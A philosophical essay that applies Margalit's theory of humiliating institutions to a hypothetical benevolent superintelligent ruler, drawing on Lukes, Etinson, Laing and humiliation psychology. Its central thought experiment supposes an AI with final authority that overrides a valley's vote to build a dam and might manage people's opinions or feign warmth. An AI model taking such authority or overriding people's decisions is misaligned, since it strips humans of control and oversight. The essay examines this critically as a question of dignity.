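# Humiliating institutions and rule by a benevolent superintelligence

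## What makes an institution humiliating?

In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate the people under their authority. He had in mind institutions such as schools, prisons, welfare offices and police forces. One can also apply his test to a ruler he did not consider, an artificial superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human being or human organization) that governs people competently and wishes them well. Prisons and ministries humiliate people through brutality, carelessness or lack of money. Such a ruler would have none of these problems, and it is not obvious that its subjects would have anything to complain about.

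### The reason and the feeling

Margalit defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider his or her self-respect injured. The most important phrase is "sound reason". Feelings have reasons as well as causes, as Margalit explains in *Upokorzenie* (2020), the Polish translation of the book's first chapter. A tiger on the loose gives a person a sound reason for fear, while an ordinary fly does not, however frightened the person is. Margalit uses "humiliation" in its normative sense, which concerns the reason, rather than its psychological sense, which concerns the emotion (felt humiliation).

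People can have a sound reason to feel humiliated without feeling it, or feel it without a sound reason. *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (Lukes 1997), a sociologist's critical essay on Margalit's book, mentions the Jews of the Diaspora, who had subtle ways of not feeling humiliated although their tormentors gave them every reason to consider themselves so. Conversely, a duke may feel deeply humiliated when the passport office sends him to the back of the queue like everybody else, but the office has treated him as one human being among others, which does a human being no injury. Margalit therefore sets aside whether poor people feel humiliated by poverty and asks, in words that Lukes quotes, "whether they have a sound reason for feeling that way".

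Not everyone accepts this priority of reasons over feelings. Statman, in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect*, finds the usual philosophical account too detached from psychological reality, and holds that to be humiliated is to suffer an actual threat to one's self-respect or an actual fall in it. Berkovski (2016), in *A Naturalist View of Humiliation*, objects that on accounts like Margalit's the victim's suffering explains nothing, since the act would be just as wrong if the victim did not suffer at all. This describes those accounts fairly, and the objection may also be fair for human institutions, because prisons that degrade their inmates without any of them minding must be rare. But a ruler far cleverer than its subjects might be able to keep them all in good spirits whatever it did to them. On a purely psychological account, it would then have humiliated no one. That is a strong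 reason to keep the normative sense, at least for this case, though doing so requires saying what makes a reason sound.

Humiliation injures self-respect, which Margalit distinguishes from self-esteem. Self-respect is the honour people give themselves simply for being human, while self-esteem is the value they place on themselves for their achievements and abilities. Self-esteem allows ranking because abilities come in degrees, so a better surgeon may think more highly of herself as a surgeon. Nobody is better than anyone else at being human, and being human entitles people to what Margalit calls the "honour that everyone deserves in equal measure".

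*Human Dignity between Kitsch and Deification* (Margalit 2007) describes the same contrast in terms of direction. Social honour runs vertically, towards people of higher rank, and horizontally, towards equals. Moral honour runs only horizontally. It extends to the cruellest criminals and even to the dead, since people do not treat an enemy's corpse as they would an animal's carcass. Margalit remarks that moral honour resembles the honour of aristocrats in one respect, which is that people receive it for who they are and not for what they do, though the family that counts is all of humanity.

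Other philosophers divide the ground differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no settled agreement about respect and self-respect. Tanyi, in *Self-Respect*, a survey chapter, describes a common division between recognition self-respect, which is a person's sense of having worth just by being a person, and evaluative self-respect, which is a person's confidence of living up to moral standards. Margalit's notion is close to the first. Tanyi cites the example of a tycoon who grew rich through bribery and fraud and admires himself for it. The tycoon has self-esteem in abundance, and Tanyi doubts that he has much evaluative self-respect. On Margalit's account he nevertheless has the same claim to respect as the people he cheated, and a prison that humiliated him would wrong him. (How anybody else can injure an honour that people give themselves is a puzzle of its own.)

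### Decent, just and civilized societies

Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate its members, and civilized if its members do not humiliate one another. A decent society can therefore include people who humiliate others, as long as they do not do so in an official capacity.

Justice differs from both. For his model of justice, Margalit uses the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls, which requires equal basic liberties and a fair distribution of social goods. Margalit concludes that a society just by this standard must also be decent, even though it might seem that its officials could distribute bread fairly but throw it at people's feet, or that it could treat its citizens fairly but degrade migrants who live under its authority without belonging to it. His reason is that Rawls counts the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society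 must distribute fairly. But a society might stop humiliating people long before it settles who should own what, and the best strategy for achieving decency may not be the best for achieving justice, so reformers may have to choose between a good chance of decency and a poor chance of justice.

Margalit judges institutions rather than relations between individuals because his subject is "the setup of the society as a whole", as Lukes quotes him. Clerks, police officers, prison wardens, teachers and judges act with institutional authority. Margalit admits that the boundary can blur, for instance when a professor says something offensive and it is unclear whether he speaks for the university or for himself. Lukes thinks the distinction is more problematic than this. Jews in prewar Austria or Poland can have taken little comfort from thinking that the antisemitism around them was only private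 opinion. And in George Orwell's novel *Burmese Days*, the racism of individual Europeans explains why their club excludes non-whites, so anyone who studied only the club's rules would miss the cause.

This seems right about human societies, but it has less force against a superintelligent ruler, which is never off duty. Whatever such a ruler tells a person carries the whole authority of government, so the line that Margalit found hard to draw for professors hardly needs to be drawn.

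### Three senses of humiliation

Margalit distinguishes three senses of humiliation to explain what counts as a sound reason. Many of his examples would fit more than one.

- **Treating human beings as beasts, machines or subhumans.** The dehumanizing treatment of prisoners is one of his examples. Guards who handle inmates as livestock, or as items to process, deny by their conduct that the inmates are people.
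- **Causing loss of basic control.** Margalit's words are "performing actions that manifest or lead to loss of basic control". Poverty is an example that he discusses at length. Parents who cannot feed or house their children have lost their hold on the most elementary aims that people have, and both they and their neighbours tend to see this as failure as a human being.
- **Rejecting people from the human family**, or the "Family of Man", as he calls it. Rejection often works through what he calls encompassing groups, such as nations, whose culture shapes most parts of a member's life. He holds that different groups embody different ways of being human, so an institution that rejects a group rejects its members' way of being human. He discusses a French school that banned headscarves.

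Lukes doubts that these senses pick out one wrong. He notes that, besides the prisoners and the headscarves, the book's examples include Uncle Tom, army instructors who mimicked the vomiting and stammering of Israeli recruits, Stalinist intrusions into friendship and private life, the Mafia's protection rackets, and the way Israeli kibbutzim treated hired Arab workers. It is hard to name a single injury that all these people suffered. Margalit replies that the senses are closely linked. He argues that rejection contains loss of control, with "rejection" describing the injury from the injurer's side and "loss of control" from the victim's. Lukes answers that an extreme insult can reject somebody without affecting that person's control over his or her life. Treating people as machines or numbers is also not always humiliating. Surgeons do so in the operating theatre, and organizers at sports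 competitions, with good reason, as Margalit concedes.

One possible common thread is powerlessness. Manfred Nowak, then the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on Torture, suggests in his foreword to Kaufmann, Kuch and colleagues' *Humiliation, Degradation, Dehumanization* (2011) that victims of slavery, torture, rape and starvation all experience absolute powerlessness, which makes them feel they have lost their dignity. This would connect much of Margalit's list, and it would raise a concern about any ruler that nobody could resist. But it does not cover the French schoolgirl, who is not powerless in that way. It also explains why people feel humiliated, whereas Margalit wanted to identify what gives them good reason to feel that way.

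Berkovski's objection to Kantian accounts supports Lukes's. Berkovski says that taunts and ridicule are typical cases of humiliation, and that it is not at all clear that they attack anybody's humanity. So Lukes is probably right that Margalit has described several related wrongs under one name. This weakens Margalit's account less than it may seem to, because an institution that treats people as livestock, leaves them without control of their lives, or casts them out does something seriously wrong whether or not these acts share an essence.

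Lukes's objection to "sound reason" matters more for a new kind of case. When asked how to recognize a sound reason, Margalit points to the three senses, but Lukes says this only raises the same question again. Almost everyone agrees that the concentration camps humiliated their inmates, but people dispute whether a particular restriction takes away control that is *basic*, or whether a particular exclusion rejects anyone from humanity, and the three senses contain no test for settling those disputes. Symbols add to the difficulty. Margalit holds that official symbols directed against a minority can humiliate it, but people can interpret symbols, especially religious ones, in conflicting ways.

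He does propose that a decent society break ties by presuming in favour of how vulnerable minorities interpret others' gestures towards them. Lukes does not trust the vulnerable always to interpret them correctly. Persecution makes people vulnerable to insult, but so do dogmatic beliefs, a passionate temperament and the prospect of mobilizing supporters around a grievance.

Lukes prefers a narrower idea, which he calls ascriptive humiliation. People suffer it when somebody with power over them mistreats them for what they are rather than what they do, as when an employer rejects a black applicant out of prejudice. He adds a less overt form, in which a dominant group presents its own experience as that of humanity in general. This idea is more precise than Margalit's but still leaves room for disagreement, since Lukes grants that it can be a deep question whether a given refusal was systematic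 or a one-off. It is unclear whether the idea applies to a superintelligent ruler. Lukes takes a list of ascribed attributes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons that includes intelligence, so a ruler that turned people away for lacking it might qualify. But his cases all set one human group above another, and a superintelligent ruler could treat all humans alike.

Margalit's criteria still let us condemn an institution that herds people like cattle, keeps them destitute or expels a group from common life, even if the victims have stopped complaining. They also imply that contented subjects and well-meaning officials, though popular as evidence, don't prove that a society is decent. (Margalit held that people can humiliate others without intending to, but that only human beings can humiliate.) The criteria don't settle how much control over one's life counts as basic, or whose reading of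 an ambiguous act should prevail. A kind ruler would avoid the clear abuses that condemn a brutal one, so its rule would raise only these unsettled questions.

### A ruler that means well

People have begun to name dignity among the things that superintelligence puts at risk, so it is worth asking what makes an institution humiliating before any such system exists. Fortune (2025) covered the October 2025 launch of the Statement on Superintelligence by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Safer machines would resolve the worry about dignity only if it rests entirely on the fear that the machines will be hostile or out of control.

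The sentence that the signatories endorsed calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It does not mention dignity, but the accompanying context paragraph does. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, reproduces that paragraph, which lists "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" among the concerns that superintelligence has raised. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), similarly refers to "erosion of dignity and human control". The Statement therefore includes the loss of dignity and control as background to its demand, but does not explain what losing dignity would consist in.

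The announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A superintelligent *ruler* is an AI system that is far more capable than any human or human organization and has final authority over consequential decisions, meaning those that shape the common future or the main course of a person's life. Where a region gets its water and whether somebody may emigrate are consequential decisions, but what to have for dinner is not. No present AI system rules in this sense.

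The thought experiment assumes that the superintelligence forecasts better than anyone else, can carry out what it decides, cares about human welfare and has no hidden purpose. It also assumes enough material plenty that nobody lacks food, housing or medical care, which removes the poverty that Margalit treats as a central case of lost control. Nobody knows how to guarantee any of this. Hardin reports a warning from leading AI experts that they do not know how to control a superintelligence, and in practice the danger of a hostile or mistaken one may matter far more than anything about decency. But cruelty and error would humiliate people under any government, so the thought experiment sets them aside to ask the harder question of whether good government by a superintelligence could also humiliate people.

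Rule by a benevolent superintelligence could take many forms. The ruler may have taken power or received it by a vote. People may or may not be able to dismiss it. It may explain its decisions and revise them in response to good arguments, or it may simply announce them. It may manage daily life closely or leave most of it alone, and it may or may not have anything like intentions or attitudes towards the people it governs. These regimes differ so much that a single verdict on all of them would be suspect.

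A small example makes them easier to compare. The people of a valley debate whether to dam their river and vote to build the dam. The ruler correctly predicts that the dam would collapse and kill 300 people, so it overrides the vote. It punishes nobody, and the valley has all the water and electricity it needs without the dam.

Margalit never discussed a case like this, so any verdict on it extends his account. The override does not seem humiliating in his first sense, since the ruler acted to save the residents' lives, although people save their cattle too. It does not seem humiliating in his third sense either, because nobody has cast the residents out of anything. Whether it humiliates them by taking away their control is harder to judge. Margalit writes of "utter loss of freedom and control over one's vital interests", and one cancelled dam does not amount to that. Yet if the ruler can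 cancel any important decision the valley makes, the residents get their way on important matters only when the ruler agrees with them. Whether people in that position still have basic control is the sort of disputed case for which, as Lukes complained, there is no test.

The presumption in favour of the vulnerable does not help much here, because every human being is vulnerable next to a superintelligence. If that is enough for the presumption to apply, it would support any grievance that anybody in the valley felt, including that of a resident who would have been just as bitter if his neighbours had outvoted him.

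If a national dam inspectorate had made the same forecast and refused the valley a permit, the residents might be furious, but few people would say that the inspectors had given them a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. Unlike the ruler, the inspectors are human. They also work under laws that voters can change, and an independent engineer can check their figures, whereas the ruler may answer to no one and may reach its forecast by reasoning that no engineer could follow. The valley loses the same dam either way, so if the ruler's override humiliates the residents and the inspectors' refusal does not, the reason must be who decided and on what terms.

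## If self-respect is one's own, how can a ruler injure it?

An old argument implies that neither the ruler nor the inspectors could humiliate anyone in the valley, whoever they are and on whatever terms they decide. It comes from the Stoics, the ancient philosophers who taught that a person's good depends only on his own judgement and character. Margalit calls the challenge fundamental to his whole project, and one can see why, because it starts from his own definitions. In his statement it runs roughly like this:

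1. To humiliate people is to injure their self-respect.
2. Self-respect is an honour people give themselves, so, unlike social honour, it needs no confirmation from anybody else.
3. What others think of a person, or do to him, therefore has no bearing on whether he should respect himself.
4. So no society can give a rational person a sound reason to feel humiliated.

If this is right, every society is decent, slave societies included. A benevolent superintelligence would pass Margalit's test, but so would a vicious one.

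### The Stoic and the slave

The argument draws on the Stoic ideal of autarchy, or self-sufficiency. Margalit contrasts this with autonomy, which requires suitable circumstances as well as a capacity, while autarchy requires only the capacity. A master does not own his slaves' thoughts, which they can hide from him, so the slave Epictetus could be as free in spirit as the emperor Marcus Aurelius. People lose autarchy only when strong emotion controls their thinking, or when they mistake things like money and reputation for things good in themselves.

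In *Enchiridion, or, The Manual*, Epictetus blames distress on people's opinions about events rather than the events themselves. He says the uneducated blame others for their condition, beginners in philosophy blame themselves, and the fully educated blame nobody. He still thought dishonour was possible. Dickinson College Commentaries explains in a note on a later passage that the Stoics thought vice brings dishonour, but that this dishonour depends on one's opinion of oneself. A valley resident who grovelled to the ruler for another dam might dishonour herself in this way, but the ruler would have played no part in it.

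The Stoics assumed that masters could not read or control their slaves' thoughts. A superintelligence might infer its subjects' thoughts from their faces and messages, and might change those thoughts by choosing what they read. Margalit notes that even for the Stoics, a society is not decent if it contributes to its members' loss of autarchy, or self-sufficiency. The Stoics believed that a determined person could always keep it, but that may be false under a superintelligence. If we extend their argument to this case, which no Stoic had in mind, it gives us reason to condemn a ruler that managed people's opinions, however contented they were, but not one that cancelled every dam in the country and left their minds alone.

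Margalit's first reply to the Stoics borrows from Friedrich Nietzsche. In Nietzsche's view, a slave who declares the outside world irrelevant to his worth is still preoccupied with his master. He resents the people around him and wants revenge he cannot have, so he claims indifference as a defence. On this account, self-respect requires a basic confidence in dealing with others. Aristocrats have this confidence and can really ignore what people think of them, while slaves only pretend to.

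Nietzsche's point does not answer the Stoics, though it may well describe many slaves. Their claim is about what people have *reason* to feel, while his is about what people of low status are *able* to feel. Somebody with a phobia of flies cannot stop being afraid, but by Margalit's own distinction his fear has a cause and no sound reason. Nor is the slave's belief in his own independence false because resentment produced it, since people often reach true beliefs from bad motives. In Margalit's account, Nietzsche even grants that the Stoic sage does see himself as free and unhumiliated (unlike the Christian, who turns the other cheek and privately sends his attacker to hell). One such sage is enough to support the Stoics' argument, because it was only about rational people.

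Perhaps anyone who withdraws support for people's picture of themselves injures them, because human beings psychologically need that support. Laing objects in *The harm of humiliation* that this doesn't explain why it would be rational for people to lose confidence when others think badly of them. People who consider themselves harmed merely because contempt will predictably wear them down are viewing themselves from the outside, like someone who tries to predict what he will do tomorrow instead of deciding.

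A more promising reply concedes part of what the Stoics say. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, worries that if victims have a sound reason to feel humiliated, then those who feel nothing seem to be getting something wrong, which further burdens people who have suffered enough. He prefers to say that victims have a licence to feel humiliated but don't have to. Epictetus can then stay calm without error, as can a valley resident who shrugs at the ruler's override, but another slave who feels deeply humiliated makes no error either. The Stoics would reply that this slave is wrong about what matters. Defending him requires saying what his master has injured, which is surprisingly difficult.

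### The paradox of humiliation

Nobody can take away a person's humanity. A ruler could record the residents of the valley as livestock, but they would be just as human as before and have the same grounds for respecting themselves. If self-respect rests on being human, it is hard to see what the ruler has damaged. Margalit calls this the paradox of humiliation. Laing cites the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who grants that failing to recognize a person's dignity may injure her in some way, but holds that "it cannot injure her dignity, at least not directly".

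One answer is that a ruler can't injure a person's self-respect, and humiliation is always a failed attempt to do so. Margalit finds this idea in the lesson Christians draw from the Passion. The soldiers who put the crown of thorns on Jesus were guilty of arrogance and had sound reason to consider themselves humiliators, even if he had no sound reason to consider himself humiliated. This explains what is wrong with cruel rulers. But it would also immediately acquit a benevolent superintelligence, which never tries to humiliate anyone, and we should be suspicious of an answer that settles the question so quickly.

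Judging from a note of Laing's, Margalit's own answer seems to be that people think of themselves as members of the "commonwealth of mankind", and that this membership depends partly on recognition. This fits his later remark that human beings owe one another respect as members of one family. Others cannot change the biological fact that someone is human, but they can refuse to accept that person as one of the family. In *Decent equality and freedom* (1997), a postscript to the debate about his book, Margalit adds that inequality and coercion humiliate partly through what they communicate and symbolize. He stresses the symbolism of untouchability, in which contact with a person is thought to pollute.

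On this account, a superintelligent ruler's opinion of people has little weight in itself, because the ruler does not belong to the human family and so cannot reject anyone from it. The ruler could still do harm by leading human beings to reject one another. It might house some of them apart, or label them in ways that their neighbours copied. If people came to trust its judgement on everything else, they might well trust its judgement about who counts.

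Statman avoids the paradox in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* by arguing for a "subjective-psychological" notion of self-respect in place of an objective one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes a similar division: on subjective views, people have self-respect as long as they value themselves by their own standards, while on objective views, some attitudes and actions show self-respect whatever the person's standards are. If self-respect is a state of mind, it can rise and fall, and it is easy to explain how other people damage it.

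Statman's account goes wrong whenever a person's feelings don't match the facts. Laing describes three men. The first thinks that everyone is laughing with him when they are laughing at him, the second is in the same position but knows it, and the third wrongly believes that people are laughing at him. If the harm lay in the feeling, the third man would suffer it and the first would not. Laing finds this implausible, and the English High Court would apparently agree, since it held in 2005 that treatment can degrade a patient who is unaware of it. Etinson cites that ruling and adds that brainwashing might also keep people from recognizing their own humiliation.

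On Statman's account, a superintelligence that kept its subjects cheerful would humiliate nobody, whatever it privately thought of them. The account also errs by counting too much as humiliation. If the ruler respected people deeply, but they slowly lost confidence from living beside something so much cleverer, the account implies that it would humiliate them daily without having wronged them. They would certainly suffer a harm, but "humiliation" seems the wrong name for it.

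Berkovski also wants an account that fits psychology, but he thinks humiliation damages how a person comes across to others. People present themselves as fit partners for cooperation, and humiliation lowers their value as partners. He imagines reading in his late grandfather's diary that he is lazy and dishonest, which makes him ashamed and leads him to reform. He then imagines an uncle saying much the same in front of their tennis acquaintances, which humiliates him. By analogy, a resident who read at home that the ruler had a low opinion of her judgement might feel ashamed. If the ruler published that opinion to the whole valley, it would humiliate her, because her neighbours might stop relying on her. The ruler relies on nobody, so she has little value to it as a partner that she could lose, and on Berkovski's account the audience that matters is therefore other humans.

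### Is "dignity" too vague to help?

Some philosophers would say that these difficulties come from arguing in terms of dignity at all. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without explicitly defining it, and that writers have invoked dignity both for and against robots that care for the elderly. They argue that dignity often serves as a slogan or as a proxy for something more definite, such as equality, autonomy or protection from undue harm.

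They also distinguish intrinsic dignity from status dignity, which sharpens the paradox. Everybody has intrinsic dignity, but nothing can degrade it, so AI cannot threaten it. At most, AI could lead to people being treated as if they lacked it. Status dignity, which comes with high rank, good manners or merit, can be degraded, but not everybody has it. Anyone who says that AI endangers *human* dignity therefore seems to mean either something AI cannot threaten or something many humans never had.

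Etinson had already replied to the general charge that dignity is a mere placeholder. He compares different versions of the same crime. A thief who steals Sheila's bicycle from a rack wrongs her, but few people would call the theft an attack on her human dignity. Many more would if Sheila is disabled and the thief deliberately takes the custom-built bicycle that is her only means of getting about by herself. In a second example, a robber either shoots Charlie during a struggle or makes him kneel and executes him. Both acts kill Charlie and violate his right to life, so neither the loss of autonomy nor the breach of an inviolable right explains why the execution seems so much more of an affront. Etinson's explanation is that the execution also degrades Charlie. If "dignity" were an empty word, people's judgements about when it is at stake would not follow such a regular pattern.

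He also describes a person's basic rank as an equal in society, a status that Rueda and colleagues leave out of their division. Everybody is supposed to hold this rank, but others can attack it because it is a rank. This seems the right answer to their dilemma. They can still fairly object to loose talk of dignity, including the undefined "dignity" in the Statement on Superintelligence.

The valley example tests whether dignity is only a proxy for autonomy here. Suppose the ruler cancels the dam and sends the residents its reasons. Now suppose it cancels the dam for the same reasons but sends them nothing, because it regards explaining things to human beings as pointless. In both cases the residents lose the dam and the same amount of control, but the second cancellation is much easier to see as an affront.

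The concept can be dangerous even when it is clear. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on "dwarf-tossing" in the name of human dignity, despite the protests of Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who took part willingly and for pay. Etinson cites the case to show that dignity and autonomy can conflict. A superintelligence that reasoned like the court could forbid people many things for the sake of their dignity.

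### Standing in the ruler's eyes

On Etinson's account, the ruler's attitude matters in itself. He argues that a person fully holds a social position only if others reliably regard him as holding it. Two people are not friends unless each regards the other as a friend, and he thinks the same is true of colleagues, citizens and rulers. Others' attitudes are therefore part of a person's social standing, and contempt can lower that standing even before anyone acts on it. He applies this even to contempt that its target never discovers. A white supremacist who carefully treats his black neighbour as an equal still degrades him, because he does not regard him as one.

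A Stoic would reply that this is reputation under another name, and that wise people don't care about reputation. The first claim is close to the truth, since Etinson himself describes dignity as a kind of honour. He treats the injury as damage to something that others partly make, rather than to something that nobody can damage. But he then has to give the Stoic a reason to care about this kind of honour.

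If Etinson's account is right, a superintelligent ruler could degrade people without any unkind act. He sees no reason to think that only humans can humiliate, and because the ruler has final authority over what citizenship amounts to, its view of its citizens matters more to their standing than any neighbour's does. But he does not settle whose equals people need to be. The ruler might regard all human beings as one another's equals but not as its own, and it isn't obvious that this attacks anyone's basic rank *in society*, unless the ruler is also a member of society.

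Laing has two objections to Etinson. First, a single humiliation can harm people without lowering their status, because status depends on reliable recognition, which one insult doesn't remove. Second, people can be humiliated over things that are not social statuses. Someone may think of herself as a singer because she has the skill and values the activity, even if everybody around her is tone-deaf, and their mockery can still humiliate her. These are good objections to Etinson's account as a theory of all humiliation, but they matter less for a permanent ruler, whose opinion of people is a lasting part of their lives.

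### Standing to connect

In his own proposal, Laing tries to explain why another person's attitude should matter at all. He starts with a scene in Proust where a young singer has staked her own and her family's future on her debut. A woman who dislikes her has placed friends in the audience to mock her, and the laughter grows until the stage manager brings down the curtain. On Laing's account, the singer suffers a "loss of the standing to connect with another". She can no longer connect with her listeners in a way that lets her act as the person she takes herself to be and have them recognize her as that person. Laing calls this self-understanding a practical identity, a term from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. It can include being a parent, a socialist or a singer, as well as a human being who runs her own life.

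Laing uses "connection" to mean a harmonious emotional relation in which two people affect each other, each one's feelings depend on the other's, and both are openly aware of this. People can connect through conversation, dancing or a game of peekaboo with a baby. The relation cannot be broken down into what each person separately thinks and feels, and it is good for people in something like the way that health is. Laing can therefore answer the paradox by saying that the singer has lost a standing that was good for her, although her worth is untouched and her identity as a singer may survive too. She could regain that standing by making her listeners recognize her as a singer. Someone who answers a senior colleague's insult with enough dignity may never lose it.

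Whether anyone has such a standing with a superintelligence depends on what goes on inside it. Laing holds that if one party only mimics an emotion, the two are not connecting, and the other has a "merely apparent" experience of connection. If a ruler only simulated warmth, its subjects would have no standing with it to lose. They might be deceived, perhaps for their whole lives, but on Laing's account they could be humiliated only before other human beings. Subjects could have a standing to lose with a ruler they could really affect emotionally, but it might be very hard to tell the two kinds of ruler apart from the outside.

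The word "loss" also raises a difficulty, because people who grew up under a ruler that never recognized them would never have had this standing to lose. Laing could say that lacking it is as bad as losing it, but he has not said so. He calls his account programmatic and leaves for later work the claim that people need this kind of connection.

Suppose the ruler has real feelings and loves human beings the way adults love small children. On Margalit's account, the ruler rejects nobody, since small children belong to the human family as fully as anyone. On Statman's account, whether this humiliates people depends on how they take it, and some would be crushed to learn of it while others would be rather pleased.

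Etinson counts as disrespectful any belief that a person has lesser moral value *or authority*, where authority includes the right to make claims on others and have them count. Parents value a toddler no less than an adult, but they give her objection to bedtime less authority. So the ruler can think that the valley's residents are hopeless at hydrology without attacking their human dignity, much as a colleague can think poorly of one's work. But if it regards their objections as it would a toddler's, as noises to soothe, it degrades them, even if it hides this from them.

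Laing's account gives a similar result for a different reason. Adults connect with infants, so a ruler that saw people as infants could still connect with them, and this would be worth something. But Laing thinks that in most dealings people need others to recognize them as deserving respect and as socially competent, and an adult playing peekaboo with an infant does not recognize it as socially competent. Suppose a resident finds a safer site for the dam. She has the standing Laing describes if the ruler takes up her proposal and argues with her about the foundations, but not if it is delighted with her as parents are with a child's drawing, however sincere the delight.

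## Must humiliation be intended, and can anything but a human being humiliate?

The superintelligent ruler is not human and never intends to humiliate anyone. Margalit holds that people can humiliate others without intending to, so the ruler's lack of intent would not rule out humiliation. But he also holds that only people can humiliate, so the fact that the ruler is not human could rule it out. In his view, harsh living conditions can give someone a sound reason to feel humiliated only if they result from what people did or failed to do.

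His example is Richard III, whose body is so deformed that even dogs growl at him. Richard has an excellent reason to lament his fate, but as long as we attribute his deformity to nature, he has no sound reason to feel humiliated by it.

If both claims are right, a superintelligence could never humiliate anyone by its own acts, and only the people behind it could. This would be true even if it ruled viciously, so the second claim needs more scrutiny than the first.

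### Humiliation that nobody intends

Suppose the ruler answers the valley residents' petition about the dam with the same routine it uses to calm dogs in kennels, because it has found that the routine lowers distress in both. It wants only to comfort the residents. They would still have a sound reason to feel humiliated if they found out, because it handled their objections the way it handles barking.

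Human helpers can make similar mistakes. Lindner (2003), in *The Theory of Humiliation*, draws on 216 interviews about the conflicts in Somalia, Rwanda and Burundi. She notes that people sometimes experience well-meant help as acute humiliation, even though the helpers would never describe it that way. This concerns felt humiliation, so it does not prove Margalit's claim about reasons, but it does show that the question of whether someone has been humiliated can arise without malice.

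Margalit goes further in the case of institutions. Lukes quotes him as saying that because the agents of institutional humiliation are clerks, police officers, judges and the like, "we can ignore the subjective intentions of the humiliators". This is presumably because officials carry out practices that work in much the same way whoever is on duty. If a prison strip-searches visitors in front of a queue, their reason for feeling humiliated does not depend on whether the guard is a bully or reluctant to do the search.

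Lukes thinks Margalit contradicts himself here, because elsewhere in the book Margalit writes of the "humiliating motive of pity" behind what he calls the charity society. If help can be humiliating because the helpers pity the people they help, and so look down on them, then the helpers' state of mind seems to matter after all.

Part of this charge comes from confusing intentions with motives. An intention is what somebody is trying to do, and a motive is why he is trying to do it. A charity worker moved by pity may intend only to feed people. If he humiliates them anyway, the humiliation is unintended, which Margalit said was possible. But this distinction doesn't fully answer the charge, because if we may ignore what officials have in mind, we may presumably ignore their motives too. Two welfare offices could pay the same sums under the same rules and differ only in that the clerks in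 one privately pity the claimants. If only the claimants in that office have a sound reason to feel humiliated, Lukes is right.

It seems more natural to say that neither group has one until the pity affects how the office works. An office that exists out of pity may demand proof of misery and expect gratitude, and anyone can observe this without knowing the clerks' motives. Margalit's phrase also attributes the motive to the charity society, not to its clerks, which favours this reading. So the contradiction is probably only apparent, though Margalit still needs to explain how an institution can have a motive.

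A clerk's private feelings matter little because he works under rules he did not write. A superintelligent ruler writes the rules, applies them, and hears any appeals, so its motives are the institution's motives. Margalit's reason for ignoring what clerks have in mind therefore does not apply to the ruler. Even if the ruler does not aim to humiliate anyone, the view of people on which it acts can make its treatment of them humiliating.

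Lukes doesn't require intent either. He says discrimination can be "unconsidered and routine", and he counts as discrimination even selection procedures that contain no bias but have a disproportionately adverse effect on some group, such as standardized tests or retirement by seniority. This fits awkwardly with his remark that discrimination does people an extra harm because the reason for refusing them is demeaning, since an unbiased test doesn't refuse anyone for a demeaning reason.

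Suppose the ruler awards places to study hydrology by accurately forecasting who will do best, and this excludes nearly everyone from the valley's upper villages, where the schools are poor. A human admissions office might not have noticed the pattern. The ruler would have noticed, and it could have improved the schools. A superintelligence would probably foresee most of its side effects, so it could rarely say "we didn't realize", which is a fair excuse for many human institutions.

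### Hostility, status and an audience

Psychological experiments suggest that hostile intent strongly affects how humiliated people feel. In *Understanding the role of the perpetrator in triggering humiliation*, Fernández, Halperin and colleagues (2018) first asked participants to describe a time they had felt humiliated, ashamed or angry. Independent raters judged the humiliation episodes to be particularly unjust, with perpetrators who forced victims to think less of themselves. These perpetrators were also more hostile than those in the anger episodes. Two further studies varied the perpetrator's hostility and his status relative to the victim. Both hostility and high status increased humiliation, but hostility had a much stronger effect. Hostility increased humiliation by making the treatment seem unjust, while high status did so by leading victims to accept a lower view of themselves.

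*La humillación y su relación con la victimización por acoso* (Borrego-Ruiz and Fernández, 2024), a review of 78 publications on humiliation and bullying, explains how these two judgements combine. People who accept a lower view of themselves but think it unfair tend to feel humiliated. Those who accept it without thinking it unfair tend to feel ashamed, and those who reject it as unfair tend to feel angry. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Fernández suggests that oppressive circumstances trap victims into accepting a view of themselves that they consider undeserved.

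An audience can be one of these circumstances. In *When Is Humiliation More Intense*, Mann, Feddes and colleagues (2017) asked 115 people to imagine hesitating over a question in a political discussion. The person next to them sneers that they have no business being there if they can't give an honest and open opinion. In some versions, other participants then laugh. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who read those versions rated their humiliation at 2.84 on average, compared with 2.30 for people who read versions without laughter. Whether somebody spoke up in their defence made no difference to the ratings.

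In a second study, 99 students read six scenes of public insult. They reported more humiliation when the insult concerned their honesty, independence or originality than when it concerned their helpfulness or their respect for tradition and the elderly (4.05 against 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 7). Laughter increased humiliation only for the first kind of insult, from 3.69 to 4.38, but the design did not allow a direct test of whether the effect of laughter differed between the two kinds. The students also rated the first set of values as more important to them. If this holds more widely, people would be especially prone to feel humiliated by a ruler that made them feel dependent, at least in the Western countries these participants came from.

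However, witnesses do not seem essential to humiliation. Fernández, Saguy and colleagues propose in *The Role of Witnesses in Humiliation* that witnesses intensify humiliation but are not a defining feature of it. When people recalled real episodes, witnesses were as typical of shame and anger as of humiliation. In experiments where a professor belittled participants, witnesses increased humiliation by making the treatment seem more unfair.

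Borrego-Ruiz and Fernández cite research by Markman and colleagues, which found that when an authority figure humiliated somebody in public, the motive the victim perceived was one of the main influences on how humiliated they felt. They also report that victims who actively respond to bullying feel less humiliated because they have a greater sense of control.

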